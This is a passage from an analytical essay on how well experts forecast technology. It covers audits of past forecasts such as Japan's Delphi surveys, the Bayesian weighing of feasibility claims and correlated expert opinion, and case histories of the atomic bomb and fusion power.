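Of the 423 forecasts, 187 were for events that had not happened when the analysts checked, although the predicted dates had passed. Nearly all of those forecasts were too optimistic about when the event would happen or whether it would happen at all. A few predicted that some state of affairs would continue, so their dates mean little. If the predicted dates in the other 236 had been evenly split between too early and too late, about 72% of all 423 forecasts would have predicted the event too soon.

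The experts' 19 realised events came an average of 6.3 years earlier than predicted, which makes the RAND panel look cautious, but that average omits another 39 events that had not happened. The average may also partly reflect goals that had already been met when the panel convened. One forecast that Mullins set aside was for a light, rocket-type infantry weapon by 1984, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

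The same problem arises whenever someone computes the typical error of expert dates from successes alone. Forecasts that were far too early drop out of the sample, most often when the check comes soon after the predicted date.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan has a longer and more uniform record. The government has surveyed experts on the future of science and technology about every five years since 1971, each time looking roughly 30 years ahead. The organisers list possible developments, such as a device coming into practical use, and ask the experts in two rounds how important each one is and when it will happen. The median date becomes the forecast.

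In 2009, twelve expert panels graded topics from the first five surveys as fully realised, partially realised or not realised (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). A topic counted as partially realised if only some of its contents had come true, or if it looked realised from some points of view but not from others. About 70% of the topics were at least partially realised.

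Earlier panels had graded each survey about 20 years after the event. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* brings those grades together, and they stand here beside Yokoo's counts of topics and responses:

| Survey | Topics | Responses | Graded | Fully realised | Partially | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 2,482 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
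| Second (1977) | 656 | 1,316 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 1,727 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2,007 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2,385 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The questions in Japan's surveys got harder, so the fall in the share of fully realised topics from 28% to 10% doesn't necessarily mean the experts got worse. Respondents to the first survey expected 24% of its topics relatively soon, while respondents to the fifth expected only 2%. The fifth also had more topics about scientific understanding (6%, up from 1%) and widespread use (27%, up from 19%). According to the Institute for Future Engineering, widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to grade, so panels often settled on "partially". The share of topics at least partially realised was 64% in the first survey, then 84%, 71%, 71% and 68%, with no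 steady decline.

Yokoo reports that older surveys have more fully realised topics, but that the unrealised share stays at about 30%. The table supports this. After 20 years, an average of 71% of topics, weighted by the number of topics, were graded as at least partially realised. When panels reassessed the same topics in 2009, almost 40 years after the oldest forecasts, the figure was still about 70%. Different people did the grading in 2009, so stricter standards could have hidden some progress. Even so, the result resembles the plateau in the leukaemia trial, a pattern that can't be seen in a single goal.

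Technical problems were the most common reason the remaining topics were not realised, and in medicine and health care they accounted for more than 75% of the failures. Cost was also a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space. In electronics and communications, a rival technology had often done the same job first. The organisers sometimes listed competing technologies as separate topics, so they could hardly have expected every topic to succeed. Many unrealised topics were feasible, and the experts who took them seriously were right about that.

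The 70% is also generous because it includes topics that were only partially realised. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey as realised more than five years earlier than forecast, including an explanation of the neurobiological basis of human emotion, but the panels had graded all 13 as only partially realised. For a goal that is clearly either met or not, such as a landing on Mars, the column for full realisation is the better guide.

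The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) reassessed some of these questions more carefully, covering 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The researchers first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then sent the doubtful topics to a network of experts and took the results to specialists in each field. They too found that about 70% were at least partially realised.

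Only 147 of the topics came from the fifth survey, and the 2009 panels had already marked those as not realised. The rate for the sixth and seventh surveys alone would be about 77% if none of the 147 had been realised since, and 67% if all of them had. Either way, the rate for the newer surveys is close to that for the older ones.

None of this measures how accurate the dates were. The 2009 panels did not compare predicted with actual years, because it is often hard to say exactly when a topic was realised. Yokoo gives some indirect evidence. Topics that respondents expected early were realised more often, though they had also had longer to come true after their predicted dates. When panels looked back after 20 years, they judged that 20 to 30% of the topics forecast for a later date had already been realised, at least in part. In the life sciences, 29 of 46 such topics in the fifth survey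 had come early, while in energy and in space only one or two had. So the direction of the error seems to depend on the field, but its size remains unknown. The Japanese surveys therefore do not show that experts can predict when a technology will arrive.

### Smaller audits

Some audits cover forecasts that people made far outside their own specialities. In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight reviewers grade the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means around 80%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. Mullins graded a different selection of 32 forecasts from the same book and counted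 12 successes, or 37.5%.

In computing and communications, however, about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were right. Fye and colleagues' findings for computers agree with this, and in the Japanese surveys a high share of information and communication technology topics were fully realised. New Space Economy offers the plausible explanation that such technologies have long records of measurements, so forecasters have a trend to extend.

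Energy forecasters were less successful. New Space Economy reports that a 2002 review of long-term energy forecasts for the United States found that forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often underestimated surprises that their models left out. These included the efforts to use energy more efficiently after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Technical knowledge would not have helped anyone foresee the embargoes.

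In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti assessed predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, including unmanned systems, guns, missiles and electronic warfare, and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. This result is hard to compare with Albright's "fewer than half" because the two audits used different scales and lists of forecasts, and because armed forces can help make such predictions come true by paying for the equipment.

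### How much survives criticism

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for reliable evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and was disappointed. Muehlhauser had commissioned Mullins's 2018 follow-up and found that hard to learn from too. Several of Muehlhauser's objections apply to every audit described so far.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. The RAND panel expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be. Other old forecasts are clear, but nobody can find the figures to check them. Hardly any of the forecasters said how confident they were, which makes their calibration impossible to assess. They also had little reason to try hard, since they seldom expected anyone to check their forecasts.

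There is also usually no baseline, a simple method whose success rate shows how hard the questions were. Mullins did construct one, based on random guessing. It assumes that the guesser picks any year up to 36 years ahead, and that the event is certain to happen within 59 years, with the same chance in each year. A ten-year forecast succeeds if the event falls within a seven-year window, which has a probability of 7/59, or 12%. For a 30-year forecast, the window is 19 years and the probability is 32%. The baseline is the average over all forecast lengths, 21%.

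Muehlhauser found this baseline unconvincing, with good reason. The imaginary guesser knows that the event will happen and has to get only the date right, while real forecasters had to predict both whether and when it would happen. The comparison is therefore unfair to the experts. But Mullins concluded that the experts did better than the guesser because a statistical test failed to show that they did worse. The test result doesn't support that conclusion, and neither do the scores, which were 17% for the experts and 21% for the guesser.

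The widening window also means that long-range forecasts can score as well as short-range ones despite much larger errors in years. The rule allows a 30-year forecast nearly three times as much error as a ten-year one. In the follow-up, forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts (37% and 34%), but this need not contradict the earlier finding that accuracy falls with distance.

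Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Muehlhauser worked, published notes with the essay that raise a more basic problem. Mullins had read every statement as a prediction of roughly when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the analysts marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations had had those antennas since 1972. The notes advise against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up.

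The evidence is too weak to rely on the claim that experts are best at judging whether something will happen, or on the claim that their timing errors cancel out. It is more plausible that trend data improves forecasts of dates, but nobody assigned methods to questions at random, and forecasters may use trends where the future is easiest to predict. Separate graders in two countries found that computing forecasts had a good record. That record may reflect easier questions, but forecasters can still use it as a base rate for computing goals.

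The most robust finding is that a large minority of the goals on experts' lists remain unreached after decades. In Japan, about 30% were unreached under lenient grading. Vague wording can't explain this, because it mostly makes it easier for a panel to judge a goal partially realised.

Muehlhauser thinks that the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock asked experts on politics and economics for probabilities on questions with a fixed set of answers, so he knew in advance what score pure chance would give. On long-term questions, mostly about events three to five years ahead, the experts' probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. People forecasting outside their speciality were off by about 14. Predicting elections is very different from judging whether a machine will work, so these results are weak evidence about p for a technical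 goal. But they do suggest that knowing a subject well isn't enough to make someone good at attaching probabilities to dates.

### Why a realisation rate is not a likelihood ratio

The 70% from Japan is a realisation rate, the share of listed goals that people went on to reach. It does not mean that experts are right about feasibility 70% of the time. Nor can forecasters turn it into odds of 7 to 3 and use those as a likelihood ratio, because a likelihood ratio also depends on how often experts endorse goals that people never reach.

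Suppose people will eventually reach 600 of 1,000 goals, and a group of experts calls all 1,000 achievable. The experts are right 60% of the time, but their claims give a forecaster no information. They would have said the same about any goal, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

A second group faces 1,000 harder goals, of which people will reach only 200. As in the running example, these experts endorse 90% of the goals that people will reach and 18% of the rest. That makes 180 correct endorsements and 144 mistaken ones, a realisation rate of 56%. This rate is lower than the first group's, but the second group's likelihood ratio is 5.

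To convert a realisation rate into a likelihood ratio, a forecaster has to know how often people reach comparable goals, whatever experts think of them. The likelihood ratio is the odds of success among endorsed goals divided by the odds among all comparable goals. If 70% of endorsed goals are realised, their odds are 2.33. The ratio is then 1 if 70% of all comparable goals succeed, 2.3 if half do, and 9.3 if one in five does. How success is graded matters just as much. In the third survey, 20% of topics were fully realised after 20 years, so the ratio is again 1 if one in five comparable goals is also fully realised in that time.

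None of the audits provides the missing number, because none followed a set of goals that experts had judged infeasible. The American analysts graded predictions that things would happen. Mullins reported that the follow-up contained no forecasts that an event would not occur before some date, but missed one about fusion power, which the Open Philanthropy notes quote. In Japan, the organisers chose the topics before the respondents saw them. A topic's inclusion shows that somebody thought it worth asking about, which is weaker evidence of feasibility than an expert's statement that it can be done.

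The 70% can serve as a base rate. For a goal that resembles the topics in the Japanese surveys, a forecaster could start with p near 0.7 under a loose definition of success, and much lower under a strict one. That figure already reflects experts' interest, which helped put the topics on the list, so raising p because experts are interested in the goal would count the same evidence twice. Only a judgement that distinguishes the goal from others on the list should change p further.

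To measure the ratio directly, researchers would need a list of goals that nobody had filtered for plausibility, an expert verdict on each one, including those the experts thought hopeless, and several decades to see which were achieved. They would also have to decide how to count goals that were feasible but that nobody had funded. Counting them as failures gives the ratio needed to forecast dates, because p covers both feasibility and the will to go ahead, but it would make the experts look worse at judging feasibility than they are.

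## How much weight an expert's judgement of feasibility deserves

No audit has measured the likelihood ratio for a feasibility claim, so forecasters have to estimate it for each claim they hear. Experts usually call a goal achievable if people are in fact going to reach it. Most of the difference between strong and weak claims therefore comes from another probability: the chance that the expert would have said the same thing if nobody were ever going to reach the goal. In the running example that chance was 0.18. If the chance of the claim for a reachable goal stays at 0.9 and p starts at 0.6, other values give these results:

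| Chance of the claim if nobody ever reaches the goal | Likelihood ratio | p after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 0.03 | 30 | 0.98 |

Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio have to take account of everything the forecaster already knows. A forecaster who has just heard one expert call a goal achievable will expect a colleague from the same laboratory to agree, perhaps with probability 0.95 if people will reach the goal and 0.8 if they won't. The colleague's "yes" has a ratio of only 1.19 and raises p from 0.88 to 0.90. A "no" would be much more informative because the forecaster expects a "yes". Its ratio of 0.25 would cut p to 0.65.

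A claim of feasibility also adds little if the starting forecast already reflects it. Engineers have said since the 1960s that a crewed Mars landing is possible, so another engineer's agreement should not change the forecast unless that engineer knows something new.

### Feedback and evidence

People learn to judge well when they find out quickly that they were wrong. Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement and Klein for studying people who judge well, such as fire commanders, yet they agreed on most of what they had expected to dispute. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood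 tests came back positive. Stock traders don't meet them, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it.

Most experts are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. A rocket engineer learns within minutes whether an engine works, but may retire before learning whether anyone reaches Mars. The engineer's opinion of the engine therefore deserves far more weight than their opinion of the whole expedition.

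An expert's confidence is a poor guide to how reliable their judgement is. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure how each would turn out, even after the training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no value. Kahneman and Klein say that people tend to be overconfident when their evidence is both flimsy and redundant. This can easily happen in a field whose members keep repeating the same argument to each other.

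How much weight a claim deserves also depends on what the expert bases it on, as the history of the nuclear chain reaction shows. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, but he knew of no such element. A physicist who called a chain reaction achievable in 1934 had little more than an impression to go on, and could easily have said the same if no suitable element existed. In the spring of 1939 experimenters found that uranium gives off more than one neutron when its nucleus splits. Physicists then had a known route, and the claim could be wrong only if the measurements were mistaken or there was an unforeseen obstacle. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago proved the claim in December 1942 by running the first reactor.

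Outsiders can check an expert's proposed route to a goal step by step, but not an expert's impression that the goal is feasible. Impressions may also be unstable, since people shown the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a formula applies the same weights every time. If an expert can offer only an impression, it is worth asking again a few weeks later to see whether the answer has changed.

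### Selection, money and words

Scientists who think a goal is hopeless tend to work on something else. Suppose 100 qualified people consider entering a field. If the goal is reachable, 60 judge it feasible and join, and if it is out of reach, 20 do. Either way, everybody in the field thinks the goal is feasible, so a survey will produce a unanimous "yes" with a likelihood ratio of 1. The number of people who joined is the informative figure, and a survey that reports only percentages omits it. People who considered the field and stayed away, or who joined and left, are also worth surveying.

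The National Research Council makes a similar point about groups, which often form because their members already think alike and may then be less willing to consider other views. It also says that asking only older, established experts about the future is a common mistake, because younger researchers will probably create the technology.

Selection also affects which experts a forecaster hears from. If each of 20 experts independently has an 18% chance of endorsing a goal that people will never reach, the chance that at least one endorses it is 1 − 0.82²⁰, or 98%. A company looking for a favourable quotation will therefore almost always find one. An endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 5, as in the running example, if the forecaster picked the expert at random, but only about 1.02 if the company picked the expert.

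Money and reputation can have the same effect. The National Research Council advises forecasters to ask who would gain or lose most from the technology. When the Space Task Group declared Mars within reach in 1969, NASA's budget was shrinking and the agency's head, Thomas Paine, sat on the group. NASA's leaders had reason to make that claim whether or not anyone would make the trip. The claim could still be true, but a forecaster should have given it less weight than the same claim from engineers with nothing to gain.

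Claims that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. If the chief engineer of a rocket company says that the company's Mars plan cannot work, the most likely explanation is that it can't. Similarly, a scientist who calls an unfashionable goal achievable risks looking foolish, so the endorsement is stronger evidence than praise for a goal that everyone admires. Because that risk can keep scientists quiet, a lack of endorsements for an unfashionable goal is only weak evidence against it.

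An expert and a listener may mean different things by "achievable". In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When asked what he meant, he said "ten percent". The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* treats the exchange as a lesson in poor communication and in the value of putting numbers on estimates.

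"Achievable" is at least as loose as "remote". An expert who uses it for anything that physics allows will endorse many goals that nobody ever pays for, so the endorsement will have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for eventual success. Forecasters can avoid much of the confusion by asking the expert for a probability and how much money and effort the expert is assuming.

### Agreement among experts

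If 20 experts made independent mistakes and each endorsement had a likelihood ratio of 5, a unanimous "yes" would multiply the odds by 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. No real panel deserves that much trust, because its members tend to make the same mistakes.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much shared error reduces the value of a group. Suppose that n experts each estimate some quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

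effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 experts with r = 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never passes it:

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

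If colleagues' errors are correlated at r = 0.5, expanding the panel from 20 to 100 of them adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent expert, whereas adding one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds the equivalent of a full one. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes work by Hogarth showing that an adviser who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than one with a better individual record. For a claim about a new reactor, a materials scientist from another industry may therefore give a more useful second opinion than the reactor designer's most eminent colleague.

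The formula depends on some strong assumptions. Clemen and Winkler concentrated on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. The simple version above also assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated and no expert has a systematic bias. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, likewise finds that a group of dependent experts is worth an equal or smaller number of independent ones, but can calculate the exact number only in some cases and gives bounds in others.

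Another difficulty is that the formula applies to estimates of a quantity, such as a cost, whereas a feasibility claim is a yes or a no. If each expert's evidence follows the same normal distribution, the group's likelihood ratio is the typical individual ratio raised to the power of the effective number. Twenty experts with a ratio of 5 each and r = 0.5 would then have a joint ratio of about 21, enough to raise p from 0.6 to 0.97. This is only an approximation for real endorsements.

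It may be easier to estimate the chance that the whole field shares one mistake. Suppose that, if people will never reach the goal, there is a 10% chance that a shared error would lead every expert to call it feasible anyway. A unanimous "yes" then has a probability of at least 0.1 if people will never reach the goal, and at most 1 if they will. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 10, no matter how many experts agree, and p cannot rise above 0.94.

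Broomell and Budescu report measured correlations between experts' judgements. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If their errors were as closely correlated as their forecasts, the 13 people at *Time* would count as 1.6 independent forecasters. But good experts also agree because they are all close to the truth, and the formula uses the correlation between their errors, so the published figures probably overstate r. Nobody has measured r for claims about distant goals, so the forecaster has to guess it.

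Experts make correlated errors because they have similar training, use the same data and methods, and discuss their views with each other. A Delphi survey increases this correlation after its first round, so agreement in the first round is better evidence than the same level of agreement in the last. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) argue in *How wise is the crowd* that people whose answers converge tend to be accurate, but their argument applies to independent, unbiased estimates.

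### More evidence or better reasoning

Experts may deserve deference because they have evidence the forecaster lacks, or because they reason better from the same evidence. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, calls the first kind database experts and the second analyst experts.

An engineer who has seen unpublished tests of a heat shield is a database expert, whose advantage is evidence. Once the engineer publishes the results, a forecaster who can interpret them equally well has no reason to defer. A mathematician checking a published proof is an analyst expert, whose advantage is reasoning. A forecaster could read every line of the proof and still learn a great deal from the mathematician's verdict. Forecasters should therefore ask a database expert for the evidence and check whether an analyst expert's past conclusions were sound.

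Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes what complete deference would involve. If you treat a weather forecaster as an "expert" in Elga's sense, your probability for rain, on learning that hers is 60%, is also 60%:

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H)

But suppose that you have secretly been seeding the clouds. She doesn't know this and gives rain a 5% chance. You shouldn't adopt her 5%, and you shouldn't ignore her either. You should adopt the probability that she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a "guru". If X is the information that you have and she lacks:

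P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

Outside forecasters often have relevant information that the engineer lacks. They may know that funders have cancelled most programmes of a certain kind, while the engineer who calls the goal achievable has never checked. The forecaster can then usefully ask the engineer, "How likely is success if the budget is cut by half in the third year?" The answer combines the engineer's understanding of the project with information that only the forecaster had.

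Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely right, even to a guru. If a trusted weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that the forecaster had gone mad. Similarly, *Preemptive Authority* reports that most philosophers would doubt experts' authority if they predicted a rain of millstones. Bayes' rule also supports this doubt. If you give an event odds of one in a million, an expert's claim with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the odds only to one in a thousand, so the expert is still far more likely to be wrong.

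Elga argues that if you consider an adviser's judgement as good as your own, you should give their conclusion the same weight as yours. Otherwise you could list your disagreements, assume that the adviser had made most of the mistakes and conclude from this alone that you were the better judge. Forecasters who trust base rates can make the same error. If they rate engineers as less reliable every time the engineers disagree with a base rate, they are assuming, without showing, that the base rate was the better guide.

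Elga leaves open how far to trust a given adviser because the answer depends so much on the subject. In technology forecasting, it will often differ between parts of the same claim. Engineers usually have more evidence than the forecaster about whether each step will work, and reason better about it. But they may know no more about whether anyone will pay for the technology, and Tetlock's results give little reason to think they are better at turning knowledge into probabilities. It therefore makes sense to defer to them about the steps and much less about the overall probability of success.

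### Claims that something is impossible

Writers who share Clarke's distrust of scientists who call something impossible often tell the same few stories. The philosopher Toby Ord tells three of them in *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had already used the same three in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

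Ord concludes that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology, but that their record is not good enough "to bet our lives" on. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine", and by Ord's account Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility in 1939 and was soon in charge of the first reactor. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for 50 years, and the brothers flew two years later.

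Only Rutherford's remark tests Clarke's law. Fermi gave the chain reaction a probability, and Wright made a claim about when people would fly, which implied that they eventually would. Wright's remark is evidence that even the person closest to success can be badly wrong about the date.

Aird agrees with Ord's conclusion but thinks the stories support it less well than it seems. Rutherford's pessimism irritated Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed, so the timing was no coincidence. Historians also dispute when Szilard had the idea and how fully he had worked it out. Ord mentions in a footnote that Rutherford may have been trying to hide a possible weapon. Fermi's 10% may have been well calibrated, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The Wright story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in 1908, and he may have misremembered or embellished it, or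 made the original remark in frustration.

Aird's more important objection is about how people choose such cases. Writers who look for experts' mistakes will find four good examples whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The list therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between those two possibilities, as does the company's favourable quotation. Four equally bad mistakes in a random sample of four forecasts would be strong evidence for the lower figure.

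In the comments, one reader replied to Aird that the link between Rutherford and Szilard makes the case stronger, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that a dismissal would provoke the discovery. The same reader objected that Aird had only speculated about the Wright story and had no evidence against it. On Fermi, a commenter replied that a forecast that misleads its listeners is hardly better than a wrong one. Only a few years before building a reactor, Fermi had thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, which suggests that most of the information needed to judge it was still missing.

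Another reader defended the use of selected cases, arguing that if there have been only about 100 very important technologies, and two of them surprised almost the whole world, the rate of such surprises is at least 2%, even if the examples were cherry-picked. This is a good argument for a minimum rate of surprise in general, but some of that surprise had little to do with expert error. Yudkowsky notes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird replies that this was a secret wartime project, and that the British, German and Soviet governments also had nuclear programmes.

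Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Ord needs to show only that eminent scientists sometimes dismiss things that turn out to be possible, and the Rutherford case shows this. Clarke's "very probably wrong" is a claim about how often such dismissals are wrong, and these cases cannot support it. They give a forecaster reason not to reduce p to zero after a dismissal, but they don't show how far to reduce it.

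### One route or every route

The better argument for discounting experts' dismissals is that showing a goal to be infeasible requires ruling out every route to it. Gwern observes in *Technology Forecasting* that critics tend to examine one design, find a step that won't work and declare the goal out of reach. Engineers then replace that step or do without it. People learned to fly without copying a bird's wing, and Edison needed only one good light bulb filament after hundreds of bad ones. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of producing bomb material at once because any of them might have failed.

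Suppose a goal has four possible routes, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If an expert knows of only three routes and correctly shows that none of them will work, the fourth still has a 20% chance. Backup methods also help within a single route. If each step of a five-step route has two independent methods, each with a 90% chance of working, the route works with probability 95%, compared with 59% for one method per step.

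Rutherford's mistake fits this pattern. He was discussing experiments that bombarded atoms with protons and on average used far more energy than they released. He was right that this method would never be a source of power, but a chain reaction driven by neutrons could be one.

One of the two kinds of exception Gwern allows is a general law that rules out every route at once. To show that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) cannot work, for example, a critic would have to show that the brain loses the relevant information within minutes or hours of death. Multiplying 10% chances for each step of a particular plan would not be enough, because there may be ways around most of the steps.

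The other exception is a bottleneck, a step that every version of the technology requires. Gwern compares two proposed ways of producing a human genome with chosen traits. Selecting embryos over many generations in the laboratory would require technicians to reliably turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, and Gwern thinks there is probably only one effective way to do that. Building a genome from scratch could use any of several methods, so Gwern expects it to succeed first, even though embryo selection had a head start.

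The argument is weaker when the routes share an obstacle. Four designs that all need the same unavailable material are in effect one design, much as 20 experts with the same training may count as only two independent ones. The argument also doesn't account for who will pay to try all the routes. The Manhattan Project and Apollo could run several in parallel because money was hardly a constraint, but few goals are funded that well.

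So the weight of a dismissal depends on its grounds. The probability that an expert merely lists the faults of the known routes might be 0.8 if people will never reach the goal and 0.4 if they will, since early designs usually have serious faults. Such a list halves the odds of success and lowers p from 0.6 to 0.43. The probability that an expert shows that the goal would violate the conservation of energy might be 0.5 if people will never reach it but only 0.001 if they will, so this would lower p from 0.6 to below 0.01.

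## How long achievable goals have taken

Knowing how far to trust experts about feasibility helps to estimate p, but the waiting-time distribution, G(t), has to be estimated from how long people have taken to reach comparable goals. Those times vary widely. Scientists tested an atomic bomb about five years after two physicists first described how to build one. A leading physicist expected fusion power by 1975, but it still supplies no electricity to any grid.

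| Goal | Early expert claim | Date experts gave | Position in late 2026 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1940 | End of 1943 (given in 1941) | First test in July 1945 | 5 years |
| Cloning from body cells | 1971 | 2000 | Cloned sheep announced in 1997 | 26 years |
| Large quantum computer | 1997 | No agreed date | Not built | 29 years so far |
| HIV vaccine | 1984 | 2003 (given in 1992) | No licensed vaccine | 42 years so far |
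| Fusion electricity | 1955 | 1975 | No working power station | 71 years so far |

### The atomic bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, gave the British government what the Air & Space Forces Association's *Seeing a Super-Bomb* (2013) calls the first technical description of a workable atomic bomb. Other physicists had argued that a uranium bomb was impossible. Frisch and Peierls (1940) replied in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that these physicists had overlooked nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. They concluded that a moderate amount of it would be "an extremely efficient explosive". They proposed separating it with about 100,000 tubes and setting it off by bringing two pieces together quickly, but gave no date by which a bomb could be built.

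In July 1941, the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, completed a report on a uranium bomb. The committee had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now judged the bomb practicable. Engineers in industry estimated that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943, about two and a half years after the report, if "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character" arose. The first test took place four years after the report, so the work took about 60% longer than estimated.

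Deciding to build the bomb took up part of the extra time, since the US Army took charge only in the summer of 1942. The committee had warned that any considerable delay would set the bomb back by the same amount. Its report also helped bring about the decision. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, a draft reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, days after an American report had disappointed him. A well-argued claim that a goal is feasible can therefore bring it about sooner by persuading people to fund the work.

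Frisch and Peierls were right that an atomic bomb was feasible. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) explains that their analysis was fundamentally sound, although their estimate of the critical mass (the smallest amount of uranium that can explode) was far too low. They estimated 600 grams and suggested a bomb of about 1 kilogram, but the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. At 100 grams a day, the plant they described could have supplied their bomb in 10 days but would have needed 640 days to supply the Hiroshima bomb. An error of this kind delays a goal but leaves it achievable.

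The United States made up for such errors largely by spending more. The committee had estimated that a separation plant would cost £5 million, and the whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly £500 million at the time. The two figures cover different amounts of work, but few other projects could have paid anything close to the difference.

Dates became more accurate as fewer steps remained. In 1941, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* estimated that radioactive materials could hardly serve as weapons within a year of the first chain reaction, which meant "not earlier than 1943". Fermi's reactor produced that reaction in December 1942, so this earliest date was about right. Near the end of the project, its head, General Leslie Groves, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that he expected the first uranium bomb "about 1 August 1945".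 The Americans dropped it on 6 August.

### Fusion power

In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy and told the delegates that no basic scientific knowledge showed controlled fusion to be impossible. This is the weakest of the four strengths of feasibility claim. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos* quotes him as still predicting that someone would find a method "within the next two decades". According to TIME's *The Atomic Future*, some scientists thought him highly optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative.

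At the next conference, in 1958, journalists asked Bhabha how much longer it would take. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, he answered twenty years "minus two", so his date had slipped by only about a year. The magazine also describes a nuclear spokesman of the period who relied on a poor base rate. He argued that the fast breeder reactor would take about twenty years to reach practical use because new technologies normally did.

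Bhabha's prediction was either off by 47 years or has still not come true, depending on the goal. He spoke of a controlled release of fusion energy, which the National Ignition Facility in California arguably achieved in December 2022, when a fuel pellet released 3.15 megajoules after lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target. But TIME reported that he had predicted useful electric power by 1975. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, roughly a hundred times what the fusion released.

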